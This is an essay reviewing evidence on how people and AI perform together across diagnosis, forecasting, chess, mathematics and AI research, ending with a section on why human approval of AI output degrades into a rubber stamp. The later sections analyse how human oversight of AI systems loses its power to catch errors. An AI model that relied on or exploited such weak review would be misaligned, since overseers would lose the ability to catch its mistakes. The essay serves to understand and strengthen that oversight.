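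In the older experiment that Riedl and Weidmann used for comparison, where 1,621 people received advice from AI but could not reply, people with AI also did better on average than either alone. But almost all of their gain came from following the AI when it was right, and they achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible if they had always known whether to trust the AI or themselves. On the logic questions, their advantage over the better of the two might not have held for a new set of questions. The two experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not be the only reason their results differed.

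Working well with AI seems to be partly a separate skill from solving problems alone. People who did better alone tended to do better with AI, with a correlation of 0.34 overall and 0.64 among participants who had answered more questions alone, which allowed a more precise estimate. AI also narrowed the gap between people, partly because those who already scored well had less room to improve.

People did better with AI if their messages took account of what information it had and what it still needed. People who wrote this way did little better than others when they worked alone. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others know theory of mind, and it also predicts how well people work in human teams. But Riedl and Weidmann measured it by having language models rate the messages, and a clear message will get a better reply whether or not its writer was thinking about what the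 AI needed. They accept that they cannot establish the cause from their data.

Both AI models in the chat experiment date from 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 would almost certainly answer most of the experiment's questions correctly on their own, leaving fewer errors to correct through conversation.

### People who never learn the right answer

Participants in most of these experiments had little chance to learn how to work with the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 papers from the 2024 review. In a typical study, people completed about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and without learning which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions that gave participants this feedback.

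Combinations of people and AI with feedback beat the better of the two alone by an average of 0.12, and those without it fell short by 0.17, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers. The average was then 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. One plausible reason is that explanations make wrong advice more convincing unless people can find out how often the AI is wrong.

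None of the studies randomly varied whether people received feedback, so some other feature of the studies may explain the difference. The positive figure also comes from only 24 comparisons, and its margin of error includes zero. Still, Berger and colleagues make a good case that short experiments without feedback underestimate what people could achieve with practice.

However, people might learn to follow the AI rather than correct it. In three studies that had published results for each case, participants moved towards the better-performing AI over time if they had useful signals about its quality. This improves the joint result, but someone who learns to follow the AI in almost every case contributes almost nothing to that result. Feedback can also be slow outside the laboratory. A radiologist who wrongly clears a mammogram may not find out for two years, if ever.

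### Mixed groups of doctors and models

So far the people and the AI have mostly interacted, but a formula can also combine answers collected from them separately. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had submitted to an online platform for 2,133 written cases. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each to rank its five most likely diagnoses.

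Zöller and colleagues gave a diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight that reflected the accuracy of the physician or model that made the list, estimated on separate cases. Suppose the weights are equal and a physician lists a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second. One model lists pneumonia first and the clot second, and another lists heart failure first and the clot second. The clot gets two points, pneumonia one and a half, and heart failure one, so the group's diagnosis is the clot, although only the physician put it first.

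Mixed groups of physicians and models did best. The five models together beat 85% of the physicians, but adding a single physician to them improved the result further. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians also improved the group's result more than adding another physician did.

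This worked because physicians and models made different mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong diagnosis, but a physician and a model did so less often. The medical vocabulary that Zöller and colleagues used contains over 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers can be spread across many diagnoses while correct answers count toward the same one. On a yes-or-no question, any two respondents who are both wrong must give the same answer.

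The gain would probably be smaller in a real clinic. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over very common or very rare ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement they measured as an upper bound. The improvement was also smallest for the best model, and all five models are now at least two generations old.

### When the best person made the best model worse

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a more recent study with stronger models, had the opposite result. People and AI models predicted which of 30 technology projects, all raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in late 2025, would raise the most. Nobody knew the outcomes yet, so the models could not have learned them in training. The people and models read the same anonymous summaries, each about 500 words long.

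Csaszar and colleagues scored each ranking by its correlation with the final ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74. The best of three investors with business-school training scored 0.45, the worst scored 0.04, and a ranking compiled from the choices of 346 managers scored 0.19. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave 0.67, worse than Gemini alone. The researchers call this an "augmentation trap".

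Combining Gemini with another AI model, GPT-5 Mini, gave 0.77, though with only 30 projects this small gain could be chance. A little algebra shows why a second model could help when the best investor did not. Suppose two rankings have correlations $a$ and $b$ with the truth and $r$ with each other. If both count equally, the correlation of their average with the truth is approximately

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2+2r}}$$

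From the published scores, this formula gives the correlation between each partner's ranking and Gemini's, and the value that correlation would have to stay below for the combination to beat Gemini alone.

| Gemini's partner | Partner's score | Combined score | Implied correlation with Gemini | Helps only below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best investor | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

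The investor added more diversity than GPT-5 Mini, because the investor's ranking differed more from Gemini's. But GPT-5 Mini was almost as good as Gemini, so it could help even while agreeing with Gemini most of the time. A partner as weak as the investor would have needed to be far more independent of Gemini to help. Even the best possible weighting would have given the investor almost no weight and left the score at 0.74.

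The gap in skill was much smaller among the doctors and models. Individual physicians left the right diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the models left it off in 34% to 54%. Zöller and colleagues also weighted each source by its record, while Csaszar and colleagues used simple averages and votes. People had no information that the AI lacked in either study, though in real life a doctor sees the patient and an investor can meet the founders. Csaszar and colleagues say their results don't rule out gains in richer settings like these, or when people and AI work interactively.

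How badly the people did also depends on the measure. A few projects raised most of the money, and an investor may care only about finding those. The five projects that the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's five raised 50% as much. The managors put the less successful projects in nearly random order, which lowered their correlation but would have cost an investor little.

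### Three ways of using the same tool

Results can also differ because people use AI in different ways. In the forecasting pilot reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) asked 78 people in teams of three to estimate the chances of real events, such as economic and political developments, and gave some teams a language model. Each person made their own forecasts, which Ming scored by squared error on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering "50%" scores 25.

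| Forecasters | People | Error |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |

People using AI had an average error of about 13.6, only slightly better than people alone and far worse than the models alone. Nine of them did better than any of the four models alone, and another nine would have done better by always answering "50%". Ming suggests that the second group used the AI to reinforce their first guesses rather than to challenge them.

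This is weak evidence for a general rule. Ming sorted people into working styles after the fact, so their styles may reflect who they were rather than explain their accuracy. The forecasters also worked in teams, so the nine people are not independent cases. The best group's advantage over the models' average fell just short of statistical significance. Ming presents the work as preparation for a larger trial.

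Even so, two of the findings resemble those of Riedl and Weidmann. Scores on reasoning tests did not predict who forecast well with AI, but scores on a questionnaire about taking other people's perspectives did, modestly. Ming gave another group a model that refused to answer and only prompted people to reason. In that group, 30% reasoned back and forth with the model, compared with 21% of those with ordinary models. Those who would otherwise have copied its answers did about as badly as people forecasting without AI, and almost everyone disliked it.

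### Whether other models can supply the difference

If people help an AI model mainly because they make different mistakes from it, adding a different AI model might help just as much. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested combinations of models on 113 forecasting questions about events in mid-2025. They allowed five forecasts per question and tried every way of dividing these among five models, with at most three from any one. The best combination used two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

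They then applied the removal test for contribution to machines, removing each model in turn and finding the best team without it. On a scale where always answering "50%" scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, removing Grok 4 lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points, and removing the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because another model could fill in almost as well. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but its forecasts were less like the others'.

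The differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues give no margins of error, so they trust the order more than the exact figures. But the result shows that different models can supply useful diversity, and the specially trained model suggests that developers can create some of it on purpose. A company that relies on one person for an unusual point of view might get part of the same benefit from an unusual model.

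That experiment included no people, so it cannot show whether a person would have added more than Grok 4 did. The diagnosis study comes closest to a direct comparison. A physician still improved a group of five models from five developers, but those models were from GPT-4's generation. In the venture tournament, which used newer models, a second model appeared to help and the best investor did not. A fair test would start with a varied team of the best current models, add either a person or one more model, and compare the gains.

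For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT models to choose the studies and extract the numbers, then used a Claude model, from a different company, to recheck a random sample of 30 papers at each stage. Claude agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes. The researchers also checked small samples themselves. They warn that models from different companies may still make the same mistakes, and they want larger, independent audits.

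## What people still contributed as machines improved: chess, forecasting, mathematics and AI research

Most experiments compare people with one version of an AI system, often in a single session, so they cannot show how people's contribution changes as the system improves. Chess can show this because people have played against computers, and later alongside them, for decades. In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. In 1997, as world champion, he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. His next idea, described in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010), was for people and machines to play as partners, and he introduced this kind of chess in 1998.

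### Human-engine teams in chess

In June 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which entrants could use any help they liked. Three of the final four entrants were grandmasters with computers, but the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire who used three computers and four chess engines (programs that choose moves). According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), some of their opponents had ratings 1,000 points higher than theirs. Without computers, a player rated that far below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 300 games. Two versions of Hydra, a machine with far more computing power than the amateurs had, also entered. Both went out before the finals, and ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* notes that only the version with some human help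 had any chance of qualifying.

Kasparov attributed the result to the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. In a passage that HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* reprints, he concludes that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. People still cite this story as evidence that a human-engine team beats an engine alone.

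The final lasted only four games, and the amateurs won it by a single point. But seven more freestyle tournaments followed by 2008, and *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that human-engine teams consistently came first, although engines were already stronger than any person. The teams' advantage is less clear in the quality of their moves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, from the University at Buffalo, used a 2013 engine to grade 850 freestyle performances and about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the grading engine's moves, but did slightly worse than the engines playing alone when ranked by average size of error.

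Shoresh and Loewenstein also simulated such teams to see what makes them effective. The teams paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, which learned chess only by playing against itself. When the two proposed different moves, a "manager" chose between them. The table shows the share of points each team won over 1,000 games against another engine. Maia and Leela were about equally strong in these games.

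| Who chose the moves | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a strong engine | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team managed by a network trained on the team's own results | 0.54 |
| Team managed by an "oracle" that could simulate the opponent's replies | 0.80 |

The strong engine would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves, but it was only a fairly good manager. It tended to pick moves that it could have followed up well itself, even though Maia and Leela had to play the rest of the game. The trained network began with no knowledge of chess and never saw the proposed moves, but it managed better than the engine because it learned from results which partner to trust in which kind of position.

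Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions while keeping Maia the same. At the first step, both the strong engine and the trained network still made the team better than Leela alone. At the next two steps, neither did. The oracle still found a few moves where Maia could help, but it did so by knowing exactly how the opponent would reply, which nobody knows in a real game. No people took part, so the simulation shows only that choosing between the partners' moves gets harder as one partner becomes much stronger than the other. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, describe the same problem for a person working with a much better engine, who has fewer and fewer chances to improve its move but just as many to spoil it.

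The skills that win chess games also changed when players could use engines. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players through ordinary tournaments, tournaments for human-engine teams and tournaments for engines alone, with data up to 2017. In ordinary games, a rating about 180 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. When both players had engines, the same advantage made no measurable difference. A player's past results with engines did matter, and these were unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill.

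Krakowski and colleagues conclude that people had found a new role in selecting, tuning and managing engines. But the human-engine teams in their data played only against each other. Some people made better partners than others, possibly because they interfered less, but the results don't show whether anyone improved on an engine playing alone.

### A world championship without wins

Correspondence chess players may use any engine and can think about a move for days or weeks, so they should be the people most likely to still improve on engines. They did so in the past. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship in 2022, once beat an opponent by looking further ahead than the engines of the time could. A book on the opening and the engines both recommended castling, because it left White a pawn ahead, but Black could then block the dark squares and draw. Edwards moved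 a rook instead, reached a different ending, and won. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls that he could still win such games by out-researching his opponents "not that long ago", but says that engines based on neural networks have changed everything.

Both of his own wins in the championship final were unusual, since one opponent apparently entered a move wrongly and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Apart from those, The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counts one ordinary win in the other 120 games. The next final, which ended in August 2025, had no ordinary wins. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records 126 draws and ten wins. A former champion, A. S. Dronov, had died during the event, and the ten players who had not already drawn with him were each given a win and shared the title. By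 August 2026, players in the following final had finished 54% of their games, and Tani's next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026) lists all of them as draws.

The players may still be contributing something despite so many draws. They might draw with each other only because they are all equally good at managing engines, and they might beat an engine that nobody managed. In the online discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player describes comparing several engines whose weaknesses he knew, and searching opening books for mistakes to lure opponents into. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* also calls research into openings a joint effort of player and engine, though it was promoting a database of correspondence games. A simple test would be to enter an engine with its standard settings, run by a beginner who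 only passes on its moves. If it drew all its games too, the experts would be adding nothing to the result.

Human-engine teams beat engines in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008. There is little reason to think they still do, although direct tests are rare. Of the 84 recent chess studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped, only seven measured whether people and AI did better together. The team that won in 2005 would not have won without its amateur players, but a correspondence player today probably adds only an occasional half point, if anything. People evidently still enjoy playing, since entries for the preliminary rounds rose by 23% in 2026.

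### Forecasting

Human forecasters were still well ahead of AI in the first half of 2025, after human chess players had lost their lead. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that use language models to forecast. Metaculus headed its report on the first quarter of 2025 "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". In the second quarter, 54 bot-makers competed on 348 questions, of which the professionals answered 96. *Q2 AI Benchmark Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) reports that the professionals' lead was very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.00001$).

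That lead was about 20 points per question. The scores depend on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, the lead is

$$100 \,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{professionals}}}{p_{\text{bots}}}\right)$$

If the professionals gave a company a 61% chance of filing for a stock-market listing by March, the bots gave it 50%, and the company did file, the professionals would lead by 20 points on that question. A year later, the professionals' lead had almost disappeared. Metaculus reports that 173 bots competed on 297 questions in spring 2026, and that the professionals answered 99 of them. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) gives the professionals' lead for May to August as 0.26 points, a statistical tie. In the example, they would have that lead if they had said 50.13% and the bots 50%.

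Bots also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. It was the first time a bot had won, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). In the spring, a bot using a Claude model had come 33rd of 1,130, but it had mostly beaten people who skipped many of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast on more than three-quarters of them. A single win involves some luck, so the tie with the professionals is stronger evidence than the Cup win.

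The professionals may still be useful despite the tie. Combining two forecasters improves most on the better one when they are about equally accurate and make somewhat different errors, so a joint team of professionals and bots might now do better than either alone. That advantage could disappear quickly if the bots keep improving. Metaculus compares the two teams with each other, so its headline result does not measure how much a combined team would gain, and the smaller experiments on mixed forecasting gave conflicting results.

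People may also be helping the machines indirectly. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with superforecasters, people who have exceptional forecasting records. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where traders bet on events, and forecasters receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether anyone had improved on that price. Of the forecasters with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than if they had copied it, and none did better by more than chance could explain, given that the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. The superforecasters' median did not beat the price either. Good scores on these questions may therefore owe a lot to the traders and would be harder to get without them, though ForecastBench cannot show how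 much harder.

As bots improved, some people moved from forecasting to building forecasters. Bot-makers choose which model to use, what it should search for and how many of its forecasts to average. In the survey for the second quarter of 2025, they recommended reading a bot's reasoning on past questions and then improving its instructions. After the autumn contest, 39 bot-makers described their methods, and Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that these choices matter much more now that everyone has access to the best models. This role is very like the one that Krakowski and colleagues found in chess. The evidence has the same weakness, because all the bots compared had human builders. It shows that some builders are better than others, but not how well bots would do without them.

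### Four kinds of mathematical work

Mathematicians choose a problem, find a proof, check it and try to understand why the result is true. A single person used to do much of this work, but AI has taken over parts of it at different times.

The invariant subspace problem is a good example. Take an operator $T$, which turns each vector into another and respects addition and scaling. A subspace $M$ is invariant if $T$ never moves a vector out of it:

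$$T(M) \subseteq M$$

In two or more finite dimensions, with complex numbers, there is always a line that $T$ maps into itself, so an invariant subspace always exists. With infinitely many dimensions there may be no such line. For example, the shift

$$T(x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots) = (0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$$

has none. But it does have a larger invariant subspace, which consists of all the sequences that begin with zero, because shifting one of them gives another sequence that begins with zero. The problem asks whether something similar always happens. More exactly, it asks whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector and the whole space. (A bounded operator cannot stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor.)

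The invariant subspace problem had been open for decades when Anthropic posted a five-page paper on 2 December 2026. The paper resolves it in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, one of Anthropic's internal models found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

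People therefore supplied the problem long before the model existed, and the model found the proof. People and software both checked it. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so it could have shown that the argument was valid without the researchers' help. Somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, but this is a much smaller job than checking a proof, and it can be done once. By the removal test, the researchers who confirmed the argument probably added little to its reliability, although before proof checkers existed, readers like them were the only protection against a mistake.

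Skill at choosing problems is also worth less when a machine can attempt many of them. Mathematicians need good judgement about which problems are ready to be solved, because a bad choice can waste years of their time. OpenAI's model must have attempted more than 3,700 open problems to solve its 372 in October 2026. A company that can make that many attempts has less need of someone who can tell in advance which 372 to try. But people had posed the problems and thought them interesting, and a machine that works through a list of their questions relies on that.

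The remaining human contribution is understanding. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians value a hard problem partly for the ideas they have to develop to solve it, and they may miss those ideas if a machine supplies the answer.

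This is a strong argument about what mathematics is for, but it gives people a different role in the work. If the aim is for people to understand, mathematics needs them as a concert needs an audience, which doesn't help to play the music. A mathematician who studies the new operator until its construction seems natural has achieved the goal the medallists describe, but the proof was just as correct beforehand.

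Machines can also help people understand. Two theorists simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, but they needed an existing proof to start from. In chess, Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment by Schut and colleagues, who extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were missing from human games and taught them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters then did better on their own. How much people understand may depend on whether anyone teaches them, and a company trying to beat its competitors has little reason to do so.

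### Who signs the paper

*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that around half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution by late November 2026. There is no agreed way to credit it. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic names Claude as the author, as it did for the invariant subspace paper.

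An author's name has traditionally shown both who had the ideas and who is responsible for them, and there was no need to distinguish the two when one person did both. Naming Claude accurately shows who found the proof, but Claude cannot resign or lose a job if the proof is wrong. A company can take responsibility for a mistake, but its name doesn't show whether a person or a model had the idea. Crediting only people keeps somebody responsible, but if a paper's main argument came from a model, readers could easily mistake the human author's responsibility for skill. Mathematicians could avoid this problem by listing the two roles separately, as film credits do with the writer and the producer.

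### Research on AI itself

AI companies now use their models to develop the next ones, and the figures they publish seem to conflict. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Google DeepMind reported in October that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

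Both could be true of the same company. Suppose engineers and AI make 100 code changes in a week. The AI makes 12 with no help. For another 60, an engineer writes a sentence or two of direction and the AI does the rest. For the remaining 28, an engineer does most of the thinking. By DeepMind's measure, 88 of the changes needed a person. The AI "led" either 12% or 72% of all 100 changes, depending on whether an engineer who writes a sentence or two of direction counts as leading.

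The companies also measure different things. Research and development includes planning experiments and interpreting results as well as changing code. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings from its own models, so an error in how they judge leadership would affect the figure. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to the company's filing to sell shares, which Infobae describes in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). That share doesn't measure who leads the work, because an engineer may lead by deciding what to build and reviewing the result without writing any of the code.

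These figures don't measure contribution, because they don't compare the result with what the AI would have produced without the person. An engineer who corrects a fatal design error and one who types "carry on" both count as having steered. DeepMind came closer to reporting a result when it said that its progress had not sped up significantly even though AI wrote most of its production code. If so, writing code had not been limiting its progress. But in November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the effect became large only that autumn or they refer to different kinds of progress.

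### Whether machines are learning to choose

In all four fields, people have moved from producing the work towards choosing what to do and checking the results. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) likewise recommend that people in general concentrate on specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing systems. They add that this shift is so far barely visible in data on jobs.

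People have tended to move away from producing work themselves, most of all in chess, where engines have been ahead the longest, but there are exceptions. Professional forecasters still produce forecasts as good as the best bots'. The theorists who simplified the 3-SAT proofs produced new mathematics after a machine had settled the question. DeepMind's 88% includes changes to which people contributed their own work as well as direction.

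A more serious problem with Margondai and colleagues' advice is that machines can also learn to choose and check. In AI research, the skill people most often claim for themselves is "taste", a sense of which experiments are worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn tested it in *TasteVal* (October 2026), using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, which stayed the same throughout, ran them so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared the model with the best expert attempt on each task. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently in its experiments.

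Models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they would have started around a quarter as efficient as the best experts and matched them near the middle of 2026. Margondai and colleagues, citing a 2025 report, describe an older comparison on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench. Human experts outscored the best AI agents by two to one when given 32 hours, but the agents were far ahead when the limit was two hours. People's advantage then was in long projects, where the choice of what to try next matters more.

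The comparison covered only eight tasks, and someone had already decided they were worth doing. The experts and the model also competed instead of working together, so an expert might still have improved the model's choices occasionally. But the best attempt among several experts is a demanding standard, and a reviewer who is less than half as efficient at choosing experiments will have trouble telling which of the model's choices to overrule. Similarly, in the chess simulation, the weaker partner still offered good moves long past the point where any realistic manager could identify them.

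Machines have therefore begun to take over choices that serve a goal someone has already set, such as which move to play, which partner to trust or which experiment to run next. The results of these choices can be scored, and a machine can learn from the scores. People disagree about what makes a mathematical question interesting or a line of AI research wise to pursue, so those choices can't be scored in the same way. A machine could still choose which questions and research to pursue, and might choose well by most people's standards. But if people stopped making these choices, they would lose control over what the work is for, though the proofs and experiments might be just as good.

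## When human approval becomes a rubber stamp

Many people who no longer do a piece of work themselves still have to approve it. A reviewer is a *rubber stamp* if they approve wrong work almost as often as right work. A reviewer who approves 97% of sound contracts and 20% of faulty ones is a useful check, but one who approves 97% of both is a rubber stamp, even if they spend an hour reading each contract in full.

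The ratio of these two rates determines how much an approval should change anyone's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{approved})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{approved})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose nine in ten of the contracts that an AI system drafts are sound, so the odds that any given contract is sound are 9 to 1. The useful reviewer's approval raises those odds to about 44 to 1, while the rubber stamp's approval leaves them unchanged.

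A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is a rubber stamp. If 97% of contracts are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, and so does one who rejects three in every hundred at random. To tell the two apart, someone has to know which contracts are faulty, for example by planting a few faults.

It can also be reasonable to accept work without checking it. Most people never check a calculator, because calculators have a long record of being right. They would accept a wrong answer as readily as a right one, but their trust is justified, and it does no harm unless somebody counts their acceptance as a second safeguard. A customs officer who opens one crate in twenty at random catches only about 5% of the bad ones, so approval of an unopened crate means little. But the checks show roughly how many crates are bad, and they may deter smugglers. Some signatures are a formality.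 No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, and nobody relies on the monarch to catch drafting errors. A rubber stamp is dangerous because other people believe there was a real review.

### Why a sensible reviewer stops objecting

Suppose a reviewer catches half the errors and rejects 5% of good outputs. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs when the AI makes 20 errors, and when it has improved and makes only two.

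| Errors made | Errors caught | Good outputs rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The reviewer approves 95% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones both before and after the AI improves, so they are equally perceptive throughout and not a rubber stamp. But after the improvement, 50 of their 51 objections are mistaken. Each mistaken objection delays the work and takes a colleague time to answer.

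With 20 errors, a reviewer makes about five needless objections for every error caught, so objecting is worthwhile if a missed error is more than five times as bad as a needless objection. With two errors, a missed error has to be about 50 times as bad. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times as bad should therefore object when there are 20 errors and approve everything when there are two. The dominance trap, in which people stop improving on an AI that is better than they are, has a similar cause.

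This reasoning fails if the remaining errors are worse than the ones that were fixed. Developers find frequent mistakes first, because those show up in testing. Suppose an AI system no longer misspells customers' names but deletes their records once in a thousand jobs. Missing an error may now do thousands of times as much harm as objecting needlessly, but the reviewer has mostly seen misspellings and may still judge the harm of an error by those.

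### Rare errors, long shifts and short deadlines

The calculation assumes that the reviewer keeps catching half of the errors, but people tend to catch a smaller share when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in images resembling airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

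Some of these misses happened because people gave an answer they didn't intend. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct their last answer. With more realistic baggage images, though, Wolfe and colleagues found that the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves, largely because they had become less willing to report a target. A sensible reviewer would make the same change based on the table, but these people made it without calculating anything.

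Attention also fades. Between 1948 and 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about one double step in six during the first half-hour and one in four after that. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an essay on AI agents that ask for permission, suggests that an engineer's attention fades similarly after dozens of clicks on "approve".

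Time pressure seems to make experts' AI-assisted estimates less accurate without making them abandon correct answers more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The important question was whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of this line 67 times, correcting an error 29 times and creating one 38 times. The harmful switches made up about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but the experts' final estimates were further from the truth under pressure. The 7% understates how easily the AI misled them, because the 560 assessments include those in which a harmful switch was impossible, since the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

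### Reviewers who cannot tell

A person may review an AI's work carefully and still not know enough to see an error. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives indirect evidence of this from about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude rated each user's knowledge of the task at hand. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or better knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached this standard 4% of the time and experts 15%.

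These figures are about directing an agent, which differs somewhat from reviewing its work. The rating also depended partly on whether users corrected Claude, so it doesn't separately measure what they knew beforehand. Still, most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, which suggests a reviewer may need only a working knowledge of the subject.

Sometimes reviewers have the skill but lack the information. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that paused so often for minor faults that its operators got used to pressing the P key to proceed. Between 1985 and 1987, software errors led it to give six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died. Operators saw messages such as "Malfunction 54", which contained no information about the dose, so even an attentive operator had little basis for deciding whether to proceed. Approval boards in large companies can also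 lack information because they are far from the work. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites research by the group DORA, based on more than 23,000 responses, in which software changes that needed approval from an outside board failed no less often than others.

### Deferring to the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that usually warned them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to give a warning, the students who had it missed 41% of events. Students without an aid missed 3%, although both groups had the same gauges.

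A more recent experiment separately measured how people responded to right and wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them answers from an AI system that cited its sources. The physicians rated whether the sources supported the AI's answers and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

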